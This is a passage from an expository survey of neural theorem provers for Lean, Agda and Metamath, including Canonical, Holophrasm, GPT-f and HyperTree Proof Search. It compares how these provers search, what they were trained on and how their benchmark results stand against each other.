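Terms also reflect how the tactics that produced them work. Lean 3 stored the tactic proof of the integer theorem with an extra `id`, a function that returns its argument unchanged. Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, is a more substantial example. Han and colleagues' script splits on whether P is true and leaves the case where P is false to `tauto!`, a tactic for propositional logic. A person could finish this case in one step, because P implies Q when P is false, and the assumption (P → Q) → P then yields P.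 The term that `tauto!` builds first turns the assumption into "either P → Q fails or P holds", then derives a contradiction in each case. A model trained on this term learns a method suited to a general-purpose program.

Tactics and the elaborator do a lot of searching. Han and colleagues consider it an advantage that "the work done by these subroutines is preserved in the proof artifacts", where a model can learn from it. In an experiment on human-free proving, however, this is a problem because it exposes the model to human design.

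In *Nazrin*, Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026) use terms to filter out some of these habits. They object that a human script often reflects which tactic its author happened to like, and that a polished proof doesn't show how it was found. A textbook proof about limits, for instance, starts with a value of δ that the author worked out at the end. Their program converts finished terms into sequences of "atomic" tactics, simple moves with a finite number of options at each step, and tries to put the steps in an order a prover could discover them in. It succeeded for about 58% of 170,180 theorems.

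They used this data to train Nazrin, a small neural network that reads an expression as a graph of symbols. It proved 57% of a sample from a later part of Lean's standard library and 34% of one from a later part of mathlib, with a limit of 15 seconds per theorem. They gave Nazrin the right lemmas in advance for the comparison with other automatic tactics on mathlib, so these rates are not comparable with PACT's. It uses no pretraining text but still learns from human proofs. Its moves also include `induction`, `rewrite` and `decide`, which runs a decision procedure, so the interface is not quite minimal.

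### Searching for terms

A program can also search for terms without any training. Norman and Avigad (2025), in *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean*, present one that does this for Lean. Given a = b and b = c, for example, Canonical proves a = c with the term

```
Eq.rec (motive := fun x t => a = x) h₁ h₂
```

`Eq.rec` is the basic rule for equality, which lets any property of b carry over to whatever equals b. The prover has to choose the property, called the motive, which here is "a equals x". This holds when x is b by h₁, and therefore when x is c by h₂. Choosing a motive is much like choosing the middle expression B in Metamath's eqtr4i.

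Canonical starts with one hole, picks a function or variable to put there, and creates new holes for its arguments. If the types can no longer match, it backs up and tries another choice. It often fills later holes first, because they can determine earlier ones. Suppose one hole is a number n and the next is a proof that n = 1000. Filling the proof with reflexivity sets n to 1000, whereas trying the numbers in order would take a thousand attempts. The program explores partial terms with few alternatives before those with many. On harder problems, it tries an average of 23 million choices per second.

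Canonical can find expressions that seem to require insight. By Cantor's theorem, no function f from a set to its subsets reaches every subset, and the usual proof uses the set of all x that do not belong to f(x). Canonical constructed this set in under a second after Norman and Avigad supplied two lemmas, including the fact that no proposition equals its own negation. So Polu and Sutskever's remark that missing terms can hardly be discovered mechanically is too strong here as well, at least when the proof is short and someone has picked the lemmas.

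Norman and Avigad tested Canonical on 74 statements from the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial on basic arithmetic. It proved 62 (84%) in a total of 51 seconds. Duper, which uses methods from automated theorem provers, proved 45 (61%), and Aesop, which searches through combinations of tactics, proved 27 (36%). Canonical did better mainly because Duper and Aesop do not attempt induction. All three received hand-picked lemmas, mostly taken from the reference solutions, so human proofs still helped even though Canonical had not trained on any.

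Canonical first failed on an equation that only rearranges a sum of eight numbers. The tutorial solves it with the tactic `simp`, and Duper also solved it, but a raw term would have had to use `Eq.rec` many times. When Canonical did succeed, its terms were short. On problems that both provers solved, they were on average 18 times shorter than Aesop's and 251 times shorter than Duper's. (These lengths exclude the types of bound variables. Counted this way, the 31-symbol term above has 5 symbols.) Aesop's terms even used lemmas about subtraction, which does not occur in the game. This is further evidence that terms extracted from tactics can be a poor guide to what a proof requires.

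*Implementing Dependent Type Theory Inhabitation and Unification* (Norman and Avigad, 2026) describes Canonical-min, a version of the program in 185 lines of Lean. It is a type checker that stores the rest of the check when it reaches a hole and resumes once the search has filled it. Canonical-min solved all 31 problems in a new benchmark, compared with 8 for Twelf, 6 for Rocq's `sauto` and 2 for Agda's Mimer. Norman and Avigad chose problems that depend on features their method handles in full, and they describe the differences as largely qualitative, so the scores are weak evidence about performance on ordinary mathematics.

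### Agda, and language models that write terms

Agda users normally write terms directly. Kogkalidis, Melkonian and Bernardy (2024), in *Learning Structure-Aware Representations of Dependent Types*, note that tactics do not yet play a major role there. Their example is a recursive function that proves m + n = n + m. It has one clause for each combination of zero and nonzero numbers, and it calls itself on a smaller number where a textbook would appeal to the induction hypothesis. Agda still fills in implicit arguments, so its users have an elaborator but hardly any tactics.

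Kogkalidis and colleagues made a dataset from Agda's libraries by replacing each subterm in turn with a hole, much as PACT does for Lean. They then trained a small network, Quill, to rank the available lemmas by relevance to a hole. Quill's input includes the structure of each type but no names, so it cannot rely on them. On files from the standard library, where fewer than 1.5% of the candidates were relevant, it reached an average precision of 50.2%, against 10.9% for an ordinary Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. (A score of 100% would mean that every relevant lemma ranked above every irrelevant one.) Its score fell to 27.0% and 22.5% on two libraries written in other styles, which suggests that part of what it learned was specific to the standard library's style. Quill only ranks lemmas and does not complete proofs.

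Language models for Lean mostly write tactics. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes this as the more common style for both people and models, because every step produces a new goal to look at. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats a proof as a sequence of tactics during training and counts each tactic that runs without error as a verified step. Tactic proofs and term proofs can overlap, though. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the sample proof that a = b implies b = a is `exact h.symm`, in which the single tactic `exact` takes the complete proof term `h.symm`.

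Brough's work on the real numbers is a rare recent case of a language model writing terms throughout a proof. Brough gave Claude Code detailed proof sketches that already contained the mathematical ideas, and it turned them into Agda terms that passed the type checker. The thesis describes this experience but gives no success rate. No benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how well language models prove theorems in Lean or Rocq by writing whole terms without tactics, let alone without the elaborator.

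## How neural provers for Metamath work and what they proved

Between 2016 and 2022, researchers built three notable neural provers for Metamath: Holophrasm, GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search. All three work backward from the theorem, as in the proof of 3 + 2 = 5. Neural networks propose steps, an ordinary program checks that each step is legal, and a search algorithm selects the next goal to work on. The share of test theorems proved rose from 14% to 72%, although each system was tested on a different set of theorems.

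### Holophrasm's search

*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) searches a tree with two kinds of node. A goal node holds a statement to prove. A step node holds a theorem and a substitution that would reduce the goal above it to new goals. For example, if the root is (3 + 2) = 5, one step node under it might hold the theorem eqtr4i with (4 + 1) substituted for B. That step has two goals under it, (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) and 5 = (4 + 1). A goal is proved once all the goals under any one of its steps are proved.

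Much of Holophrasm's method comes from Go programs, which combine a network's initial rating of a move with the search results so far. Unlike a Go program, Holophrasm cannot list every legal move, because a variable like the B in eqtr4i allows infinitely many. Whalen calls a variable unconstrained if it occurs in a theorem's hypotheses but not in its assertion. In the human proofs that Whalen used for training, 426,000 of the 1.2 million steps apply a theorem with at least one such variable. Holophrasm therefore adds steps to a goal gradually, about one for every three visits.

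The guesses come from small neural networks. One of them, the relevance network, ranks the library's theorems for a given goal. It turns the goal and the hypotheses of the theorem being proved into a list of 128 numbers, v, and each library theorem T into another such list, w. The score of T is vᵀWw, where W is a table of weights learned in training. Since w does not depend on the goal, the program can compute it once per theorem and store it.

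The generative network then writes expressions for the unconstrained variables, one symbol at a time, and can produce up to 20 alternatives. The payoff network estimates whether a goal is provable. Training it required both positive and negative examples, so Whalen used the relevance and generative networks to propose steps for goals in human proofs. The new goals produced by these steps served as negative examples unless they were also among the positive ones.

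The search runs in passes from the root downward. At a step node it moves to the least promising unproved goal, since the step fails if that goal does. At a goal node it either adds a new step or moves to the existing step with the highest priority:

x/n + 0.5 · v/n + √(log N / n)

Here N is the number of visits to the goal, n is the number of visits to the step, and x is the total payoff the search has recorded for that step. The number v (not the list of 128 numbers above) is the networks' initial rating of the step. It is 1 for the highest-rated theorem with the highest-rated substitution and smaller for anything else. The first term is the step's average payoff, the second is an initial preference that fades with visits, and the third is larger for steps with relatively few visits.

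Suppose the search has visited a goal six times and has two steps to choose from. The first has four visits, an average payoff of 0.5 and v = 1. The second has one visit, a payoff of 0.3 and v = 0.4. Their priorities are 1.29 and 1.84, so the search chooses the second, although its payoff and v are both lower. If the second step's payoffs stay low, its third term shrinks as it gets more visits, and the search returns to the first.

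Whalen trained the networks on the proofs of 21,786 theorems from set.mm and held out 2,720 others for testing. On steps from the test proofs, the relevance network ranked the theorem the human proof used first 55.3% of the time and in its top 20 87.4% of the time. The generative network reproduced all the human substitutions for a step 39.1% of the time with one guess and 57.5% of the time with 20. These figures somewhat understate the networks' performance, because a step that differs from the human one may work just as well.

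Holophrasm proved 388 of the 2,720 test theorems, or 14.3%, using searches at three settings, each limited to 10,000 passes or five minutes. It did best near the beginning of the library, which covers logic and elementary set theory. It proved 45.1% of the 457 test theorems among the library's first 5,000 theorems, and about 8% of the rest. Half of the successful searches needed 17 passes or fewer. Each pass adds one step, apart from some closing steps that the program adds automatically, so most of these proofs must have been short.

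Whalen posted the program's code online as *Holophrasm*. In its instructions, he mentions a bug that let the search ignore the disjointness condition on a theorem called dtrucor, which derives x ≠ y from x = y. Without that condition, one could substitute x for y and obtain x ≠ x, from which anything follows. Whalen added a temporary fix and told users to assume no proof was valid until Metamath had verified it.

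### Did Holophrasm do without hand-crafted features?

Whalen called Holophrasm the first effective complete theorem prover "to not exploit hand-crafted features". Hand-crafted features are measurements that a person chooses for the program to use, such as the number of rare symbols two formulas share. Earlier provers that used machine learning relied on them to select relevant theorems.

The claim holds up well for mathematical content. Holophrasm's networks read each formula as a sequence of grammar symbols and must learn from examples how to use equality or implication. Their input excludes theorem labels and English comments. The program also renames variables at random during training, so the networks cannot rely on conventions such as writing A for a class.

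Taken literally, though, the claim is too strong, because Whalen attached four numbers to each symbol to describe its place in the formula's parse tree: its depth, how many branches it has, how many its parent has, and which of the parent's branches it is on. The search also follows hand-written rules. The generative network may not use a symbol that the library defines later than the theorem being proved, may not break a disjointness condition, and may introduce at most one new set variable at a time. The program discards substitutions of more than 75 symbols and any step that leads back to an earlier goal on the same path. If a library theorem would reduce a goal directly to the given hypotheses, the program adds that step without using the networks' rankings.

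None of this is specific to a branch of mathematics, and most of it would suit any formal language with a grammar. The 21,786 theorems with human proofs are a much larger human contribution than the four numbers. Holophrasm learned which theorems suit which goals by imitating those proofs, without being told explicitly.

### How much speed mattered

Wang and Deng rebuilt Holophrasm to run on graphics processors, keeping the original training theorems, test theorems and five-minute limit. Their version proved 557 test theorems, compared with 388 (14.3%) for the original. They attribute the increase to the faster hardware, so the original rate partly reflected the speed of computers in 2016.

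They then added 10 million synthetic theorems to the training data. Their generator works forward by joining pieces of known proofs. For example, it can combine a proof that x² = 1 and x > 0 imply x = 1 with a proof that x³ > 0 implies x > 0, which gives a proof that x² = 1 and x³ > 0 imply x = 1. With this extra data, Holophrasm proved 600 test theorems. *REFACTOR* (2024) reached 632, or 23.2%, by training Holophrasm on a version of the library to which a neural network had added new lemmas. Both were useful improvements to a small prover, but by then GPT-f was proving a much larger share of test theorems.

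### GPT-f: a proof step as a piece of text

Polu and Sutskever replaced the separate networks with a single transformer that reads a goal as text and writes the next step as text. Given (3 + 2) = 5, it might write:

```
[[ |- A = B  |- C = B ]] |- A = C
{{ A : ( 3 + 2 ) }} {{ B : ( 4 + 1 ) }} {{ C : 5 }}
```

The first line is eqtr4i written out in full, and the second gives the substitution. Holophrasm picks a theorem by comparing the goal with every candidate in the library, whereas GPT-f has to generate the theorem's statement correctly from what it learned in training. A checker written in Python then parses the new expressions and carries out the substitution.

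Metamath proofs have no hidden state, so a language model can work from the text of the goal alone. Polu and Sutskever note that in other systems the text would also have to include things like imported modules and user-defined tactics, which would make it longer and harder for the model to handle.

GPT-f's search is simpler than Holophrasm's. The program keeps a queue of open goals, takes the one with the highest priority, samples 32 possible steps from the model and adds the goals that result from the legal steps. It does this up to 128 times per attempt. At first, it prioritizes goals by the product of the probabilities that the model gave to the steps leading to each goal, computed as a sum of logarithms.

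Suppose the model gives one opening step a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3. The search first explores the goals under the 0.5 step. If the best continuation there has a probability of 0.4, the goals beyond it score 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the search turns to the other opening step before going deeper. Every further step lowers the product, so the method tends to explore broadly and reach the end of a long proof slowly.

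To counter this, Polu and Sutskever also trained the same transformer to predict whether a goal would be proved. They ran searches on the training theorems and labeled each goal by whether the search had proved it, then trained the model on those labels. A step that produces several goals works only if all of them are proved, so a goal's value is the product of the predictions for it and its siblings. For example, two sibling goals with predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 each get a value of 0.18. The search therefore gives a step's goals low priority if any one of them looks unlikely to be proved, even if the others look easy.

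They repeated the cycle twice, each time retraining the model on the human proofs and the proofs it had found. Its success rate on validation theorems, which researchers use to compare versions of a system before the final test, rose from 42.6% to 44.6% and then 47.2%. With the new proofs but no value function, it reached only 43.2%, so most of the gain came from learning which goals were worth pursuing. Each cycle took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

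Allowing more attempts per theorem helped even more. The best model proved about 47% of the validation theorems with four attempts each and 56.5% with 32. With four attempts, doubling the length of each to 256 expansions made almost no difference. GPT-f proved 56.22% of roughly 1,000 test theorems with 32 attempts each.

This model had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The networks in Wang and Deng's prover had about 300,000, by Polu and Sutskever's count. Pretraining on text also improved the starting model a good deal, and training on generated proofs of arithmetic and algebra improved it a little, so the single-transformer design was only one reason for the higher score.

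GPT-f found the kind of missing term that had motivated the project. One validation theorem is that if n and (n + 1)/2 are both natural numbers (including 0), then n = 2m + 1 for some natural number m. GPT-f began by applying syl2anc, a theorem that leaves two formulas open. It filled these in with the claims that (n − 1)/2 is a natural number and that n = 2 · (n − 1)/2 + 1. The required m is therefore (n − 1)/2, an expression that does not appear in the goal.

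In another proof, the goal was to show that n − m is a natural number, and GPT-f introduced the formula "n − m is an integer and 0 ≤ n − m". Polu and Sutskever say that the model chose this formula, which looks like an equally good idea, because it had memorized elnn0z, the library's theorem that a natural number is an integer that is at least 0.

### HyperTree Proof Search

In *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) also used a transformer to write proof steps, but changed the search and the training. Their team, mostly at Meta, named the prover Evariste. The Metamath version has 600 million parameters and outputs only a theorem's label and the parts of the substitution that the goal doesn't determine. A parser fills in the rest. For the goal (3 + 2) = 5, the prover would output eqtr4i and (4 + 1).

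The search repeats three stages until it finds a proof or uses up its budget. In the first, selection, it starts at the theorem and chooses the most promising step, then does the same for every goal that step produces, continuing until it reaches goals it has not yet explored. The result is a partial proof, and proving all these goals would complete it. Holophrasm instead follows one path at a time, and GPT-f may jump between goals that belong to quite different proofs.

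To choose a step t at a goal, the version for Metamath uses the rule from AlphaZero. Apart from a correction for searches that run in parallel, it picks the step with the highest value of

Q(t) + c · P(t) · √N / (1 + N(t))

where Q(t) is the step's average value so far, P(t) is the probability the model gave it, N(t) is the number of times the search has chosen it, N is the total for all steps at that goal, and c sets how adventurous the search is.

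In the second stage, expansion, the model proposes steps for each leaf goal, and the search keeps the legal ones. In the third, back-propagation, the search passes values up from the leaf goals to the theorem. A solved goal has value 1, and a goal at which every proposed step has failed has value 0. For other leaf goals, the same transformer, acting as a critic, estimates the chance of finding a proof. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of the goals below it.

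Lample and colleagues illustrate this with a small example. A step at the theorem G produces goals A and B. The search reduces A to C and D, and B to E. It then solves C, and the critic estimates 0.1 for D and 0.4 for E.

| Goal | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C | solved | 1 |
| D | critic's estimate | 0.1 |
| E | critic's estimate | 0.4 |
| A | C × D | 0.1 |
| B | E | 0.4 |
| G | A × B | 0.04 |

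Before this round, the search had chosen the step at G once, with a value of 0.5. The total is now 0.54 over two visits, so the average has dropped to 0.27. Another step at G has an average of 0.3, so the search may well choose that one in the next round.

Multiplying the values treats the goals as independent, which Lample and colleagues assume for simplicity. The goals from eqtr4i are often not independent, since a bad choice of B can make both false. Holophrasm avoids the assumption by rating a step by its weakest goal, but this gives a step with one doubtful goal the same score as a step with five equally doubtful goals. In the example, Holophrasm would have scored the step at roughly 0.1.

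### Learning while searching

Evariste also learns continuously. Lample and colleagues pretrained it on mathematics papers, then trained it on human proofs from set.mm, using about a million steps from 35,000 theorems. They call the result the supervised model. Then 256 graphics processors searched for proofs while another 128 trained the model on what the searches found. The processors running the searches fetched the latest version of the model every few minutes, whereas GPT-f had to work through the whole training set before each update.

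In smaller runs, Lample and colleagues compared training on every proof that a search had found for a theorem with training on only the shortest. With eight attempts per theorem, the model trained on every proof proved 57.4% of the validation theorems, and the model trained on only the shortest proved 68.6%. Removing the critic lowered the rate on test theorems from 57.4% to 52.2%. Labeling unsolved goals as failures, as GPT-f does, made hardly any difference in Metamath.

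The main results are these:

| Model | Validation, 8 attempts | Validation, 32 attempts | Test, 8 attempts | Test, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.0% | 65.4% | 55.8% | 61.2% |
| After online training | 81.0% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 72.4% |

(One sentence in the preprint gives the eight-attempt test figures as pass@32.)

Lample and colleagues' abstract reports a higher figure, 82.6%, which is the share of validation theorems that the system proved at least once during online training. Half of the theorems it attempted during that training came from the validation set. It received their statements without proofs, tried them repeatedly, and learned from each success. The 82.6% is therefore useful to someone with a fixed list of statements to prove, but the 72.4% is a better guide to how the system would do on a theorem it has never seen.

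Practicing on the validation theorems helped more than extra attempts alone. In one of the smaller runs, Lample and colleagues gave the supervised model as many attempts as the model that kept learning. The supervised model leveled off at 66%, while the other passed 74% after seven days. Most of the improvement also carried over to theorems the model had not practiced on. With 32 attempts, online training added 15.8 percentage points on the validation set and 11.2 on the test set. The validation theorems seem to have been slightly easier, so the difference between 82.6% and 72.4% overstates the benefit of practicing on the same statements.

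Lample and colleagues trained and evaluated each version only once because of the cost. With 1,000 test theorems, luck in the choice of theorems could shift a success rate by a percentage point or two, but hardly by 11.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

It is tempting to read 14.3%, 56.22% and 72.4% as three points on one curve. The tests behind them differ in several ways:

| | Holophrasm | GPT-f | HyperTree Proof Search |
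|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems in that version of set.mm | about 27,200 | about 38,000 | 37,091 |
| Test theorems | 2,720 | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Choice of test theorems | a tenth of the library | random | random among theorems that no other proof cites |
| Effort per theorem | 5 minutes or 10,000 passes, at 3 settings | 32 attempts of up to 256 expansions | 32 attempts of up to 10,000 expansions |
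| Proved | 14.3% | 56.22% | 72.4% |

Holophrasm proved 45% of the test theorems from the start of the library and 8% of the later ones, so the choice of test theorems could matter a great deal. Lample and colleagues tested only on theorems that no other proof in set.mm uses. This excludes the small lemmas of logic that the whole library depends on, many of which are easy, but it keeps both unused minor variants and major theorems at the end of a long development. It is not obvious whether this made the test harder or easier overall.

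Provers differ in which theorems they may cite. Holophrasm and GPT-f can use only theorems that come before the target in the library. Lample and colleagues describe a rule that forbids a theorem only if its own proof depends on the target. Since nothing depends on their test theorems, this rule by itself would let their prover, Evariste, cite results from later in the library. Such proofs are valid, because one could move the target to the end of the file, but the person who first proved the theorem may not have had those results.

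The amount of search differs even more. GPT-f could expand at most 8,192 goals per test theorem over its 32 attempts, while Evariste could expand up to 320,000. Lample and colleagues cite their supervised model's score of 61.2%, compared with 56.2% for GPT-f, as evidence of the benefits of their search algorithm. The algorithm may well be better, but a search limit 39 times as large, a different model and a different test would be enough to explain the five-point difference.

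Polu and Sutskever considered their results directly comparable with Wang and Deng's, but Wang and Deng replied in a later version of their paper that the library versions differed by some 10,000 theorems and that they did not know GPT-f's time limit. Wang and Deng seem right to be cautious, although differences of this sort are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 22% and 56%. The most reliable comparisons are those on a single test set, such as Holophrasm's rise from 388 theorems to 557 and Evariste's from 61.2% to 72.4%.

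No neural prover appears to have achieved a higher published rate on held-out set.mm theorems since 2022, though a little-noticed result from 2025 or 2026 may exist. Carneiro and colleagues reported 68% in 2023, but they used conventional provers that already had the right premises. *REFACTOR* used the old Holophrasm test and excluded GPT-f from its comparison because of the difference in computing power. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) also uses set.mm, but mainly to find lemmas that shorten existing proofs.

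Most of the field has since moved to Lean. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) dates the modern era of neural theorem proving to Polu and Sutskever's paper, but the successors it lists, such as DeepSeek-Prover, mostly write proofs in Lean 4. The 72.4% figure comes from a 600-million-parameter model from 2022, so it is a poor guide to what the best models of 2026 could do in Metamath.

### Learning without tactics, with help from people

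These experiments show that a prover can learn to find proofs in a system with no tactics, where it must choose every theorem and every missing term itself. It can also improve substantially by training on proofs it found itself, as Evariste did. Machine learning in mathematics therefore does not require a ready-made set of human proof procedures.

Whether a prover could manage without people is a separate matter. All three systems had set theory, its grammar and the bare substitution interface in common. Their other human inputs were considerable:

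| Human input | Holophrasm | GPT-f | HyperTree Proof Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems with human proofs in training | 21,786 | about 36,000 | about 35,000 |
| Pretraining text | none | web pages, code, mathematics | mathematics papers |
| Theorems to attempt | from set.mm | from set.mm | from set.mm |
| Lemmas to cite | from set.mm | from set.mm | from set.mm |

Of the three provers, Holophrasm comes closest to being free of human language, because its training included no English. It was also the weakest, but it was so much smaller and slower than the others that its score is weak evidence about how much training on text helps.

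Lample and colleagues needed human proofs to start training at all. They explain that with an untrained model, "no valid tactic would ever be sampled", where a tactic is a Metamath step. A model that writes random symbols almost never produces a legal step, let alone a proof, so it has no successes to learn from. They kept mixing human proofs into the data even after online training began. Their 11-point gain therefore measures how much a prover can add to what it learns from human proofs.

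The test theorems are also easier than they would be without set.mm, because people had already proved each one and had usually put the lemmas it needs earlier in the database. When GPT-f proved that n − m is a natural number, it could use the lemma elnn0z. A prover with only the axioms would have had to discover that lemma, identify it as worth keeping, and prove it before attempting the theorem.

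## Experiments that withhold human proofs or human text

Holophrasm, GPT-f and Evariste each received several kinds of human input, so their success rates don't show which kinds mattered. To find out, a researcher has to remove one input while keeping the environment and the search fixed. Polu and Sutskever withheld pretraining text in this way, and Wang and Deng withheld training proofs. Lample and colleagues built a small environment, called Equations, for which no human proofs exist.

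### GPT-f with and without pretraining text

Polu and Sutskever trained models of two sizes on the human proofs in set.mm and varied what the models had read beforehand. Some had read nothing, and some had read 260 billion tokens of web pages. Others had read the web pages and then another 16 billion tokens, either of program code from GitHub or of a mixture called WebMath (equal parts code, mathematics papers and Math StackExchange). Each model then made four attempts at each of about 1,000 validation theorems:

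| Pretraining | 160 million parameters | 700 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.96% | 31.58% |
| Web pages | 32.34% | 39.61% |
| Web pages, then code | 33.61% | 41.55% |
| Web pages, then WebMath | 34.79% | 42.56% |

The GPT-f models in the first row were trained without any English text. Their training examples consist of goals and proof steps, without the theorems' labels or the library's comments. The larger model still proved 31.58% of the theorems, so a model can learn to prove theorems in Metamath from formal proofs alone.

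Text still helped a great deal. For the larger model, web pages and WebMath together added 11 percentage points, 8 of them from ordinary web pages. This was more than any other improvement Polu and Sutskever list, including extra attempts and learning which goals to pursue.

Pretraining on text also widened the larger model's lead over the smaller one, from less than 3 points without pretraining to almost 8 points after WebMath. The formal training data contains only about a billion tokens, and the models without pretraining went through it about 18 times, so the larger one may have had nothing left to learn from it. The benefit of text might therefore shrink if a prover had far more formal proofs to train on.

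### Mathematical knowledge or skill with symbols

One of GPT-f's training examples concerns a normal topological space J and a homeomorphism f from J to K. Set.mm writes "normal" as Nrm and "homeomorphism" as Homeo. The human proof step introduces the statement that f is continuous, which is not in the goal. A model trained on topology papers could well connect Homeo with continuity before it sees any Metamath proofs. But the same step requires the model to copy a long formula exactly and close every bracket, and training on program code would help with that.

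Polu and Sutskever grant that most of what carries over from the text may be shallow and syntactic, but they take the lower scores with code alone as a sign that some of it is "more elaborate". Scores with WebMath are about one percentage point higher than with code at both model sizes, but that is only about ten theorems in a thousand, too few to say much about mathematical knowledge.

A cleaner way to study skill with symbols is to pretrain on text with no mathematical content. *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) used random strings. Its program generates a rule such as A\*A+B=C, a substitution such as A → a, B → b, C → d+e, and the result, a\*a+b=d+e. The model is given two of the three and has to produce the third. The program keeps changing the symbols' roles, so the model cannot memorize anything about a particular symbol. Recovering the substitution from the rule and the result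 is much like matching a Metamath theorem against a goal.

After two hours of this on one graphics processor, Wu and colleagues trained the model on human proof steps from set.mm and tested whether it could reproduce the human step for a new goal:

| Pretraining | Human step reproduced |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7% |
| Produce the result | 68.8% |
| Produce the substitution | 68.8% |
| Produce the rule | 69.9% |
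| All three tasks mixed | 69.1% |
| Human proofs from Isabelle, another proof assistant | 67.0% |

Meaningless strings helped a little, and real proofs from another system did not help. The improvement of 2.2 points per step could matter more over a whole proof. If a prover had one try at each step of a ten-step proof and had to match the human step every time, its chance of success would rise from 2.0% to 2.8%. Actual provers try many steps at each goal, and Wu and colleagues did not run a proof search, so nobody knows how many more theorems the strings would help prove.

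The strings helped much more in Lean, where accuracy at writing the statement of a lemma unseen in training rose from 15.8% to 29.8%. The gain in Metamath may be small because the model already gets plenty of practice at substitution from 1.4 million training steps. Human text does not always help. When Wu and colleagues pretrained a model on translating English into German, its accuracy on an Isabelle task fell from 20.4% to 17.2%.

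More recently, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) trains two models from scratch without any human text. One writes short programs for a very simple computer, and the other learns to predict the programs' output. The first earns a reward for programs whose output builds on what the second has been learning. During training, the second model became better at predicting English, images and music, although it had trained on none of them. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish "universal" structure, such as copying and nesting, from "contingent" information about a particular source. Their models have fewer than 25 million parameters and do not prove theorems, but the result makes it more plausible that some of GPT-f's benefit from web pages did not depend on what people had written there.

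Pretraining on general text was a poor substitute for formal examples in at least one area, arithmetic. Polu and Sutskever tested their pretrained models on computer-generated statements, with and without similar proofs in the training data. Without such proofs, the larger model proved 12 of 100 additions of nine-digit numbers and 5 of 100 divisions. With 100 example proofs of each kind, it proved 76 and 32. The pretraining text, which included web pages and Math StackExchange, must have contained a good deal of arithmetic, and set.mm has lemmas for adding numbers digit by digit. The model still needed examples of how to combine those lemmas, although surprisingly few were enough to improve its results.

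### Metamath pages in the pretraining data

Pretraining on text could also have helped GPT-f by exposing it to proofs of theorems in the validation set. The set.mm library is on GitHub, and Metamath Proof Explorer publishes its proofs as web pages, so the pretraining data may have included those proofs.

Polu and Sutskever did not rule this out, and they report no search for Metamath material in their GitHub or web data. From GitHub, they kept only certain programming languages, which they do not list, and removed HTML and markdown files. Their web pages came from the same filtered collection used for GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model of that year.

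I suspect that leaked proofs explain only a small part of the gain. The website prints proofs forward in ordinary mathematical symbols, while GPT-f works backward in a plain-text notation, so it could not simply copy a proof from a page. Han and colleagues checked a similar mixture of text for Lean theorems, and leaving out the ones they found lowered the success rate by only one point. Lample and colleagues also saw large gains in their prover from mathematics papers, which presumably contain very few Metamath proofs. They found that papers alone worked better than papers mixed with code, Math StackExchange or web pages, but they give no figures.

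A researcher could check this directly by testing GPT-f only on theorems added to set.mm after the web crawl, or by retraining it without any Metamath pages. Neither result seems to exist.

### How MetaGen writes new theorems

To test how much a prover depends on human proofs, Wang and Deng replaced them with the output of MetaGen, which generated the 10 million synthetic theorems that improved Holophrasm. MetaGen works forward, which is easier than proving a given theorem because any valid conclusion will do.

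MetaGen keeps a pool of proofs and picks a theorem from the library to apply. Suppose it picks eqtr4i (from A = B and C = B, infer A = C) and the pool contains proofs of (3 + 2) = (4 + 1) and 5 = (4 + 1). MetaGen takes the hypotheses in order:

1. It matches A = B with (3 + 2) = (4 + 1), so A becomes (3 + 2) and B becomes (4 + 1).
2. The other hypothesis is now C = (4 + 1). MetaGen looks for proofs whose conclusion has this form and chooses 5 = (4 + 1), so C becomes 5.
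3. The new theorem is (3 + 2) = 5. MetaGen attaches the two proofs from the pool to this step, which Wang and Deng call grafting, and adds the whole proof to the pool.

A prover working backward has to invent (4 + 1), but MetaGen takes it from the pool. MetaGen has to make up expressions only for variables that occur in a theorem's assertion but not in its hypotheses. For example, set.mm has a theorem that infers ψ → φ from φ, where ψ can be any formula.

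Many of the theorems MetaGen generates are useless. If it had matched C = (4 + 1) with the first proof again, the result would have been (3 + 2) = (3 + 2). Grafting can also combine contradictory assumptions, such as x = 5 and x² = 1, from which anything follows. Wang and Deng filter out some of these cases but note that catching them all could be as hard as theorem proving. The better examples include a correct formula for sin(A + B) in terms of complex exponentials.

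The simplest version of MetaGen makes its choices at random, and another uses neural networks that imitate the steps in human proofs. Wang and Deng also trained two versions by reinforcement learning for the case where no human proofs are available. One is rewarded more for theorems to which a language model trained on the statements in set.mm assigns a high probability, and the other for theorems that a classifier labels as human-written.

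### A prover trained without human proofs

Wang and Deng used these theorems to train their faster copy of Holophrasm and tested it on the original 2,720 test theorems:

| Human proofs in training | Synthetic theorems in training | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None, networks untrained | 219 | 8.1% |
| None | None, text-similarity baseline | 312 | 11.5% |
| None | 300,000 from the random version | 346 | 12.7% |
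| None | 300,000, rewarded by the language model | 351 | 12.9% |
| None | 300,000, rewarded by the classifier | 357 | 13.1% |
| 2,179 | None | 454 | 16.7% |
| 2,179 | 1 million from the imitating version | 472 | 17.4% |
| 4,358 | None | 476 | 17.5% |
| 21,786 | None | 557 | 20.5% |
| 21,786 | 10 million from the imitating version | 600 | 22.1% |

The text-similarity baseline picks library theorems that share symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols, and fills in missing expressions with a language model trained on theorem statements, so no part of it learns from proofs.

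Training on all the human proofs raised the number of theorems proved from 219 to 557. Training on synthetic theorems alone raised it to 357 at best, about two fifths of that gain and only 45 theorems above the text-similarity baseline. About 2,000 human proofs, a tenth of the total, did better than 300,000 synthetic ones, raising the number to 454. The remaining 19,600 added only 103 more. The small size of the networks may partly explain this slowdown, since they could not learn as much as a model like GPT-f.

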